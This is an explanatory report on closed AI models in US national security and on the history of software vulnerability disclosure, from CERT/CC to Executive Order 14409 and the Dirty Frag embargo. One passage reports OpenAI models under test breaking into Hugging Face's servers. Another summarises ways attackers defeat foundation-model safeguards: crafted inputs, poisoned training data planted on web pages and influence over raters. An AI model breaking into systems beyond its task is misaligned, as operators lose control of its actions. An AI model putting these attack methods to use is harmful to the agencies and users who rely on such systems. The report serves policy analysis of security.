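# Closed AI in National Security and the Disclosure of AI Flaws

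## The claim, the opposing claim and the terms

Closed AI in national security means that armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence models that outsiders cannot examine. The practice has spread quickly in the United States. On May 1, 2026, the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their technology on its classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that year's campaign against Iran.

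Critics of secrecy about flaws in national security AI say it leaves them unfixed, because developers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported. Defenders answer that publishing a flaw reveals it to adversaries before anyone has fixed it. Both sides draw on an older debate about disclosing bugs in ordinary software.

### Terms

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. A closed model has weights that its developer keeps private, so others can use it only through a service or a controlled installation. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, inspect, change and run. Many people call these models "open-source", but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves that term for models whose developers also publish the training data and training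 code.

A national security system is a government information system used for military, intelligence or classified work.

A flaw is any property of an AI system that lets it fail or be misused. A model that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in poor light has a flaw even if its code has no bugs. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make the system break its security rules. A patch is a change that removes a flaw or blocks its use. In ordinary software, a patch is new code. For an AI model, it may be retraining, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a change to the surrounding software. A filter can block the use of a flaw without removing it from the weights.

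Full disclosure means publishing a flaw's details immediately, whether or not a patch exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer privately first and publishing after a patch or an agreed deadline. The developer learns of the flaw under both practices, but everyone else learns of it later under coordinated disclosure.

### Four senses of "closed"

The word covers four kinds of secrecy, and a system can have one without the others.

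Closed AI usually means AI whose weights or code are secret. Brookings points out that users of Claude or ChatGPT send in text and get text back, while only people inside the companies examine the inner workings. Outsiders can still run black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Only the developer and people it gives access to can run white-box tests, which examine the weights and internal workings.

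Restricted access means that a developer or a government decides who may use the model at all. The retired US Army general Robert Dees (2026) writes in *A retired general's warning* that Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find and weaponise unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, objects that a small group increasingly decides who may use the most advanced models, on terms that others cannot see. Anyone denied access cannot do even black-box testing.

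Test results can also be secret. According to *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports President Trump's policy, his executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for advanced models. A developer and an agency may therefore know how a model performed while other buyers do not.

Classified deployment hides how a model is used, including the data it receives, the software around it, the decisions it informs and the errors it makes. The Office of Senator Warren complained in July 2026 that the Department of Defense had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails and had not told Congress or the public how the military uses AI tools.

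Mixed cases are common. Reflection, one of the firms in the May agreements, makes open models, as DW reported. Anyone may study the weights that such a firm publishes, but once the military has adapted the model on a classified network, few people can study the adapted version or the mistakes it makes in use. ChatGPT is the reverse case, because its weights are secret but the public can use it. Even published weights can leave much about a model unknown. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned in 2024, in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, that users who have a model's weights but not its training data have "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate" its vulnerabilities.

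CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models before release covers only the most powerful closed ones. The review therefore leaves out open-weight models, which outsiders can test most freely.

### How secrecy could preserve flaws

The case against secrecy runs in four steps.

1. A developer cannot deliberately patch a flaw it does not know about. This is true almost by definition, though retraining a model for some other purpose may remove an unknown flaw by accident, or introduce a new one.
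2. Fewer outside testers find fewer flaws. This is a matter of fact, and it could turn out false. A developer's own staff, with the weights in view, might find more than a crowd of outsiders without them, or the crowd might keep finding the same few flaws.
3. Disclosure tells the developer and presses it to act. Here two factual claims sit together. A private report is enough to tell the developer; whether the prospect of publication makes the developer patch sooner is something that records of past reports can show.
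4. Closed systems therefore keep their flaws longer.

The conclusion is about time and does not settle the question of harm. A flaw that no adversary ever discovers won't be exploited in an attack, though it may still cause an accident.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026, makes a version of this argument. Its list of signatories has since grown to several hundred companies and organisations, including OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models. According to the letter, closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many teams can find and repair vulnerabilities in open ones. Its evidence is an analogy with open-source software, and it gives no count of flaws found or repaired in either kind of AI model. The analogy supports the second step only as far as AI flaws resemble software bugs. A reader of the code can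 often locate and correct a bug line by line, but nobody can read a set of weights in that way.

### How publication could help attackers

The opposing case also has four steps.

1. Adversaries read disclosures. This is a matter of fact, and its weight depends on another: how often the adversary had already found the flaw independently.
2. Patches arrive late or never. Again this is a matter of fact, and the answer may differ by type of system. The developer of a closed model can change its central service for every user at once. A copy on an isolated military network has to wait until someone installs the new version there.
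3. Military systems have few friendly outside testers. A published bug in a web browser reaches thousands of programmers who want the browser to be safe and have a copy on their desks. Hardly any of them could reproduce a flaw in a classified targeting system, and a foreign intelligence service has every reason to try. How many friendly testers there are, and what they find when an agency lets them in, is open to observation.
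4. Publication therefore gives attackers more than it gives defenders.

One can accept much of both arguments. If secrecy keeps flaws unfixed for longer and publication also helps attackers, the sensible course is to let more people test the model, have them report flaws privately and withhold the details for a time. The remaining dispute is over how long they should wait, which other users of the model should be told in the meantime, and what should happen if the developer does nothing.

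Someone who rejects even private reporting needs a stronger premise, such as that reports leak, or that the agency and the developer already know of every important flaw. Advocates of immediate publication have to show that the pressure it puts on the developer outweighs the head start it gives attackers.

### The separate case for open weights

Many of defence writers' objections to closed models concern suppliers and control, and would hold even if closed models had no more flaws than open ones. The most detailed discussion of these objections is *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 brief by Masao Dahlgren of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Dahlgren drew on two private roundtables and a series of interviews, and called his evidence preliminary. The Omidyar Network funded the work.

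Dahlgren's main points concern procurement. He says open weights would give the department more suppliers to choose from and let a second firm maintain a system that the first had built. He compares weights to the technical data that mechanics need for an aircraft. In choosing a new assault aircraft, the US Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder had not met its requirements for open design. The military could also run an open model on its own machines and adapt it to specialised tasks. Dahlgren discusses flaws more briefly, writing that access to weights is often crucial for diagnosing a failure and "might enable a greater possibility of detecting vulnerabilities". The wording is cautious, and this is the only sentence in the brief that directly makes the point about detection for the military.

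CISA came closer to the argument about flaws. It separated harms that a model's operator intends, such as a cyberattack, from harms the operator wants to avoid, such as those from a vulnerability in a model at a power company. The agency argued that public study can help with the unwanted harms because the operator has every reason to install a fix. It saw "significant value" in open models, but it too reasoned from the history of open-source software without measurements on AI models.

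Two retired officers made the case to a wider public in July 2026. In *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, James Marks (2026), a former commander of the Army Intelligence Center, objected that closed suppliers can change their algorithms, rewrite their policies or cut off access overnight. But a government can audit open-weight systems for security and maintain them itself. Patrick McSpadden, a former Air Force intelligence officer, wrote that the department can inspect, modify and fine-tune open models for its own missions. He conceded that work on highly sensitive intelligence sources, advanced weapons or strategic planning will still need tightly controlled proprietary systems. Dees, too, calls closed AI a "black box", but his complaint is that private firms hold a veto over military use. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael,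 giving "diversity of supply" as the reason for bringing both open and proprietary models onto classified networks.

Marks, citing unnamed experts, adds that restricted access hampers defenders who look for vulnerabilities. An incident that same month gives this view some support. OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safeguards on commercial AI services then blocked much of the investigation, so the company's staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Cory Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, cites the incident to argue for wider access, and discloses that his firm sells AI software to military commands. The investigators were using AI to study an attack on their own servers, so their difficulty shows that restrictions can hamper defenders, but it is not evidence about how long flaws in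 the AI tools themselves survive.

None of this settles whether anyone should disclose flaws. A firm that keeps its weights secret can still accept flaw reports from outsiders, promise not to sue them and announce each repair. Releasing weights does not guarantee that flaws will be repaired. The signatories of the Microsoft letter acknowledge that the original developer cannot control released weights. A corrected version therefore protects only those who install it. Open weights may make flaws easier to find but harder to remove from every copy in use.

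### The case for restriction

Legislators have defended closed weights as a way to keep technology from rivals. Late in 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for military purposes. According to Just Security, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for passing the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The bill could have stopped American developers from releasing weights.

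Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, makes an academic version of the case in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026). He is concerned about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a better one, which works against closed models too because the copier needs only the answers. In a 2023 experiment he cites, Stanford researchers spent $600 to obtain instruction-following comparable to that of the original model, which cost $82,000 to train. Elbaum therefore thinks that keeping weights secret is too little protection. He wants defence officials stationed inside AI companies. When a model promises a large military advantage, he also wants the military to have exclusive use of it for a period before its public release, with the company paid for lost sales. Rivals could still copy the model afterwards, but by then the military would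 have built it into its systems and the next model would be on its way.

One drawback of the plan is that the public could not test the model for flaws during the exclusive period, when the military would be integrating it. Elbaum himself warns that current military testing cannot keep up with the pace of updates, and he asks for automated checks that no update breaks what worked before.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the fullest security argument in his July 2026 reply to the open letter. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he argues that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to capable open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He also disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus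 into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even in the best case. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release.

Amodei has a commercial stake, and McSpadden suggests that Anthropic's caution serves to limit competition. Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of Mozilla, which signed the open letter, responds to the substance in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He argues that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that capable open-weight models from developers beyond Washington's reach are already in circulation. This weakens the case for restricting another model of similar ability, but it has less force for a model well ahead of any that is publicly available, because withholding those weights denies attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere.

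McCaul, Elbaum and Amodei are all concerned with who obtains a model or its abilities. Their arguments give no reason to hide a flaw from the developer who could fix it, and Amodei's call for mandatory testing is compatible with more reporting of flaws. The argument against publishing flaws needs separate evidence about how quickly attackers exploit published flaws and how quickly developers fix them.

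### Doubts about commercial models of any kind

A third position rejects the choice between open and closed. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, give attackers new ways into any military system that contains them, whoever holds the weights. Attackers can craft inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, plant malicious examples on web pages that developers later collect as training data, or influence the contract workers whose ratings shape a model's behaviour. Some attacks recover training data or copy a model's behaviour using only its ordinary outputs, so the paper argues that limiting the release of weights offers little protection.

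Their underlying objection concerns traceability, the practice of documenting every component of a system from its origin onward. Military and safety-critical engineering requires it, but developers of commercial models cannot trace data and labour drawn from all over the world. The authors quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, then the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended for operational use cases". Models built only for the military might solve part of the problem, but they would still make errors and leak information through their outputs. The authors conclude that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial models altogether.

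*Mind the Gap* argues from published attacks and does not test a fielded military system. Its strongest technical claim, that an attacker can always construct an attack that works across all existing models, also does not account for the effort involved. A filter that turns an afternoon's work into a month's may be worth having. But if the paper is right that some of these flaws have no dependable patch, each of the stepwise arguments has a false premise, because telling the developer would not lead to a repair and keeping quiet would not give the developer time to make one. A report of such a flaw would then matter mainly to the agency deciding whether to put the model into a weapon or an intelligence system at all.

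## How software vulnerability disclosure got its rules

Researchers who report flaws in AI models follow customs that programmers developed for ordinary software during about 35 years of disputes over whom to tell about a vulnerability and when. Governments later wrote separate rules for vulnerabilities that their own agencies find and may want to use.

### From private reports to public lists

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. Administrators worked out fixes separately and struggled to share them, partly because many had disconnected their machines to stop the worm. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC. Anyone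 could report a vulnerability to the centre, which passed it to the vendor (the company or group that maintains the product) and issued public warnings.

CERT/CC had no power to make a vendor act. In its early years it generally held back a warning until the vendor had a patch, so a vendor could ignore a report for months while its customers were unaware of the flaw. Researchers complained that companies ignored them, denied the problem or threatened to sue.

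Scott Chasin started the mailing list Bugtraq in November 1993 for people who had lost patience with this. Subscribers posted full technical details, often with a working exploit. Administrators could then test their own machines, and vendors had to answer to worried customers, but attackers could subscribe too. In October 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre published an essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, arguing that the people who wrote such worms had built on exploits that researchers had posted. Supporters of full disclosure replied that without publicity Microsoft would have left many of the holes open.

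### Deadlines, standards and rewards

Coordinated disclosure was already taking shape as a compromise. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a report, or longer if they kept in touch. That October CERT/CC announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, though it could move the date, for instance if attackers were already using the flaw.

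Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to look for vulnerabilities in widely used products, including those of its competitors. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Since 2021, if the vendor issues a patch within that time, the team has generally waited another 30 days so that users can install it. In 2025 it also began announcing each report within a week, naming only the product and the deadline, because companies that build on other firms' code had been learning of fixes too late to pass them on.

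The periods of 45 and 90 days are conventions. A later section takes up what happened to patching times when researchers enforced them.

Many companies still did not know how to handle vulnerability reports. Two international standards describe the process. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, such as giving a contact address, acknowledging reports and issuing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how the vendor checks and fixes flaws internally. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a date for making a flaw public.

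Bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, gave finders a financial reason to go to the vendor. Netscape offered them in 1995, Mozilla in 2004, Google in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. By then brokers and governments were paying large sums for exploits, while researchers who went to the vendor often got only thanks. Bounty programmes commonly promise not to sue participants who follow the rules. Some also forbid publication without the company's consent, so the finder gives up the disclosure deadline in exchange for payment.

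### One disclosure from report to publication

In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a vulnerability in the domain name system, which converts names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could plant a false address, so that people who typed in their bank's name would reach the attacker's machine. The flaw was in the system's design, and many vendors' products had it.

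Kaminsky first had to decide whom to tell. Someone who finds a flaw in one product normally tells only its vendor. But no single vendor could repair this system, and a patch from only one would have exposed the other vendors' customers. Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used server software for the system, and on March 31 sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters. Adding people to such a group speeds the repair but also makes a leak more likely.

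The group then had to agree on how long the embargo would last. The vendors released their patches together on July 8, more than three months after the meeting and well beyond CERT/CC's usual 45 days. CERT/CC issued an advisory the same day. Such advisories carry a CVE number, a shared identifier for the vulnerability.

Kaminsky held back the technical details for another month, until a conference talk on August 6, to give network operators time to install the patches. But on July 21 Halvar Flake, a researcher outside the group, published a guess at how the attack worked. A security firm that knew the details then posted an explanation, apparently by mistake, and within about two days others had released exploit code. By then every major product had a patch, but many operators had not installed it.

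If a vendor doesn't respond, the researcher usually tries other contacts, asks CERT/CC to step in, and publishes at the deadline even without a patch. Publishing without a patch exposes users, but it also lets them switch off the affected feature. The deadline is shorter if attackers already know about the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps the victims uninformed. Project Zero allows seven days in such cases.

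An outsider who finds a flaw in a model on a classified network has fewer options for disclosing it. The outsider probably does not know which agencies run the model, so only the developer can decide which of them to warn.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

An intelligence agency that finds a vulnerability can tell the vendor, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep it secret so it can break into foreign targets' computers. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Officials wrote the procedure down in 2010 and kept it secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for a copy. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017.

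Under the charter, ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA. The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department and finds many of the vulnerabilities, runs the secretariat. An agency submits a newly found vulnerability with its recommendation, and the others have five working days to agree or object. If discussion doesn't resolve an objection, the board votes, and an agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council.

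To weigh the case for disclosure, the board considers how many people use the product, how easily an adversary could find and exploit the flaw, how much harm would follow and whether users would install a patch. To weigh the case for secrecy, it considers how useful the flaw is to spies, police or military operations, and whether they could get the same result another way. It also considers the effect on American companies and relations with allies. If the board decides to withhold, it reviews the decision each year.

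The exceptions are broad. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners can keep a vulnerability out of the normal procedure. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

The government has published few figures. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that had passed through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. That percentage doesn't measure how long the agency held the flaws, and former officials told Reuters that it often exploited a flaw before reporting it. The first official annual count, which became public in early 2025 because of a 2019 law, listed 39 disclosures for 2023. Ten of those vulnerabilities had entered the review process in earlier years.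 The government released no count of the vulnerabilities it withheld.

The process fits AI models awkwardly. Its charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. When a targeting model misreads a photograph and no attacker is involved, the error hardly meets that definition. The intelligence argument for secrecy is also weaker if only the American military runs the model, because there are no foreign users to spy on.

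### EternalBlue and WannaCry

Critics of withholding vulnerabilities cite EternalBlue more than any other case. It was an NSA exploit for a file-sharing component of Microsoft Windows, and former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA hacking tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. One month later the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

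On May 12 a program called WannaCry began spreading through EternalBlue, encrypting files and demanding payment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a more destructive program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and other methods, and the White House later put the damage at $10 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

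EternalBlue shows that even a well-defended agency can lose a vulnerability it has kept secret. It is weaker evidence that disclosure alone prevents attacks, because most of WannaCry's victims ran versions of Windows that Microsoft had patched two months before the attack. An earlier report to Microsoft would have given them years to install the patch, but some still would not have installed it.

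### China's reporting rule

Since September 1, 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The same rule bars researchers from publishing a vulnerability before the vendor has a patch, unless they first consult the authorities. It also bars them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's vendor.

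A Chinese ministry may therefore learn of a vulnerability well before a patch exists. In 2023 the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, traced how the ministry shares its reports with other bodies, including one tied to China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft had suggested that the rule was probably behind a rise in Chinese hackers' use of zero-days. Neither finding proves that a particular attack began with a compulsory report.

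In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of products, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it, as coordinated disclosure recommends. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the government. An American developer that takes reports from Chinese researchers has to consider that the Chinese government may also learn of the flaws they report.

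### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

President Trump gave the US government a larger part in coordinating private discoveries of software vulnerabilities when he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could choose to join. The clearinghouse was to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, confirm the vulnerabilities they found, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

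In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, and said it had already begun taking reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the software checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a case for each qualifying report in VINCE, the platform CISA uses for coordinated disclosure. VINCE belongs to the Carnegie Mellon institute that also houses CERT/CC, so the centre founded after the Morris worm now handles the clearinghouse's cases.

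A separate part of the order created the classified benchmark and the voluntary pre-release review described in the previous section. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

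Both parts of the order treat AI mainly as a tool for attacking or defending other software. The clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities, and the benchmark measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The order creates no new place to report a jailbreak for a military chatbot, unless the cause is in ordinary code around the model. It also has no rule on whether the NSA, which helps run the clearinghouse, may exploit a reported vulnerability before the vendor fixes it. Participation is voluntary, unlike reporting in China, but a company deciding whether to take part would want to know if the NSA could do this.

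Specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch doubted that Gold Eagle could handle the work. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, said that CERT/CC had too few funded analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, expected most finders to keep telling the vendor first. Alex Stamos, a security executive at Corridor, saw no need for a new body. He pointed out that Congress had given the job to CISA, and he wanted the government to restaff that agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

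A central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would also be a target for theft. Moussouris warned of this, as did Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, and the NSA's loss of EternalBlue is a precedent. Companies also have legal worries. Mondaq advised them to check their liability cover before sharing anything, because the 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange cyber threat information was due to expire on September 30, 2026.

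The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes state management in principle. It warns of regulatory capture and of officials seeing companies' proprietary algorithms and weights, and it prefers the decentralised system of private reports and shared norms. It offers as a model Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos to find vulnerabilities. Glasswing avoids government control, but a single company chooses who gets the tool.

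Some critics still saw a useful role for the government. Lorenc, whose own firm runs a rival coordination project called Athena, thought the government should tell people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. Moussouris said a clearinghouse would have real value if it removed false and duplicate reports before they reached programmers. She also urged the Treasury to record a baseline at once, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the programme had helped.

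### Broken embargoes

Maintainers, the programmers who look after a piece of software, are getting far more reports from AI tools than they can handle. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that six weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic counted 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Of the 6,202 rated high or critical, researchers had confirmed more than 1,500, and almost 100 had patches. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a debate on an open-source security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley (2026) wrote that his projects' procedures were "bursting at the seams", even though the projects never keep a report secret for more than 90 days.

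Stanley was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with a language model, because he thought other people could find it just as easily. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, agreed that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, gave some evidence for this. His team was receiving duplicate reports from separate groups in the few days it took to merge a fix, according to iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

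A Linux vulnerability called Dirty Frag soon put the question to the test. With it, an ordinary user of a machine could take full control. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* recounts that Hyunwoo Kim privately reported the two component flaws on April 29 and 30, 2026. He also sent patches to a public mailing list for kernel networking code. Linux developers often fix bugs publicly in this way, without drawing attention to the security implications. On May 7 Kim gave the full details to a private list of Linux distributors, which package the system for users, under an embargo until May 12.

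The embargo collapsed the same day. A programmer who signs himself SiCk had read one of the fixes in the public code, recognised what it repaired, and published an exploit. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) wrote that he had not known about the embargo or seen Kim's account. Kim then released everything, with the distributors' agreement. In his announcement, which LWN carried, he warned that no patches existed. One of the two fixes was by then in the kernel's public code, but distributors had not yet packaged it for users.

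In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Jeff Kaufman uses the case to argue that AI undermines both long embargoes and quiet public fixes. A second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim. Kaufman argues that such overlaps, which weaken long embargoes, will become common as more groups scan the same code with AI. He says quiet fixes fail because a model can now easily check every public change for signs of a security repair. He gave the Dirty Frag fix to three leading models, and all three identified it as a security fix. When he gave them only the changed code, without the description, one rated it certain to be a security fix, one likely and one unlikely. He ran each test once and warned readers not to make much of the comparison. He favours very short embargoes because he expects AI to help defenders patch faster too.

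Dirty Frag supports his conclusion about quiet fixes more than it supports his explanation. SiCk told iTNews that he had not used AI to find the flaw, so one skilled person reading code was enough to break the embargo. Researchers had also just published Copy Fail, a closely related vulnerability, which gave everyone a reason to look at the same kind of code that week. That may be a simpler explanation for the nine-hour overlap.

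Closed AI models avoid part of this problem because a developer can change a model behind its own service without publishing code for attackers to study. Attackers may notice that a familiar jailbreak has stopped working, but a fix can still stay secret for longer than one in Linux. The fact that a flaw hasn't been fixed can also stay secret for longer.

Other participants in the mailing-list debate defended embargoes or doubted that shorter ones would help. According to iTNews, Greg Dahlman argued that AI had made vulnerabilities much cheaper to find but not equally cheap to patch, and that dropping embargoes would not close that gap. He also dismissed the fear that a model might learn of an embargoed flaw from one user's questions and reveal it to another, because training takes far longer than the 14 days that distributors keep a flaw secret. In summarizing the objections, Stanley included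 the point that finding a flaw with a public model still takes time and money, but he still advised his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, had already gone further. He described removing unneeded details from his notes on each fix and releasing the fix at once, in a passage that Kroah-Hartman later quoted. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides important fixes from distributors, who miss some of them without a warning. Fast fixes can also go wrong. According to a message quoted in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026), the public fix for Dirty Frag accidentally opened another vulnerability, which stayed open for about nine days.

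### Early fixes for members

Large companies have responded to the flood of reports with more secrecy. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, launched Akrites with partners including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and JPMorganChase. A shared team confirms reports in confidence, removes duplicates, helps maintainers write fixes and takes over where a critical package has no maintainer. It also promises to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers strike. The foundation told SecurityWeek that adversaries can use AI to work out a flaw from its published patch, and that it would therefore judge its success by how many systems had installed the patch.

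Jonathan Corbet, the editor of LWN, wrote that if language models can find these flaws, they are not secret, and confidentiality may only slow the fixes. Someone replied that this would be true only until the easy flaws ran out, after which access to a good model would no longer be enough. They disagreed about how often flaws would be rediscovered, but neither offered a measurement. Akrites (2026) has assured Linux distributors that it will use the existing disclosure channels, including their private list.

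IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell early access more directly. Their subscription service, Lightwell, supplies repaired versions of open-source packages. In its Clearinghouse Premier tier, approved customers can submit a vulnerability and request a fix for the version they use while the flaw is still under embargo (IBM, 2026). When it launched in July, only financial firms could join. LinuxStans' *AI Found 3,900 Critical Open Source Bugs* reported immediate concern that paying customers would be protected first.

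IBM answers that it sends every security fix back to the project that maintains the software, so everyone benefits eventually. But during the embargo, a member may have a fix that other users lack, and anyone who obtains the repaired code can compare it with the old version and find the flaw. A bank that runs essential services and a hospital using the same package both have a good claim to early protection. IBM and Red Hat plan to open the tier to healthcare, telecommunications and government customers later.

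## What theory says about secrecy and disclosure

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, which set out six requirements for a military cipher. The best known is that the cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures its design. Soldiers should have to protect only the key, a short piece of information they can change whenever they suspect a leak, because it is harder to replace a whole system that thousands of people have learned to use. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used."

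The principle forbids relying on secrecy, but it does not oblige anyone to publish a design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it safer, because an attacker must first work out how it operates. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it gives owners false confidence and, they say, decades of experience show that it weakens designs indirectly. They add that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has described an attack on it, so hiding the system does not stop someone else from finding the flaw.

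Cryptographers went further than Kerckhoffs by publishing their designs to test them. The US standards agency, NIST, chooses encryption methods through public competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description of its method so that others can try to break it. Companies then use the methods that survive in products whose other details they keep secret. But Kerckhoffs's principle is about design and doesn't cover whether to announce a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

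A closed AI model fits Kerckhoffs's principle badly because its weights make a poor key. A key is short, and its owner can replace it in minutes. Replacing a model's weights takes an expensive training run, and a stolen copy works indefinitely. The thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or search without time pressure for inputs that fool the version the military still uses. Keeping weights private is a sound additional barrier, but safeguards that depend on that secrecy violate the principle.

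### Swire's models

Cryptographers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when each slogan is right. He distinguishes four cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

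| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

A street map belongs in the public domain because everyone already has one. The positions of land mines belong in the military case because disclosing them would help the enemy a great deal and the army has little to learn from outsiders. In the information-sharing case, it makes sense to tell only the people who can use the information, as when banks warn one another about a new fraud.

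Swire explains the difference between computers and minefields by comparing first attacks with repeated ones. A hidden defence works best against someone who has never encountered it, and becomes less effective if attackers can easily try again and learn from each failure. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods all face repeated attacks that take little effort, so secrecy protects them less than it protects a military base.

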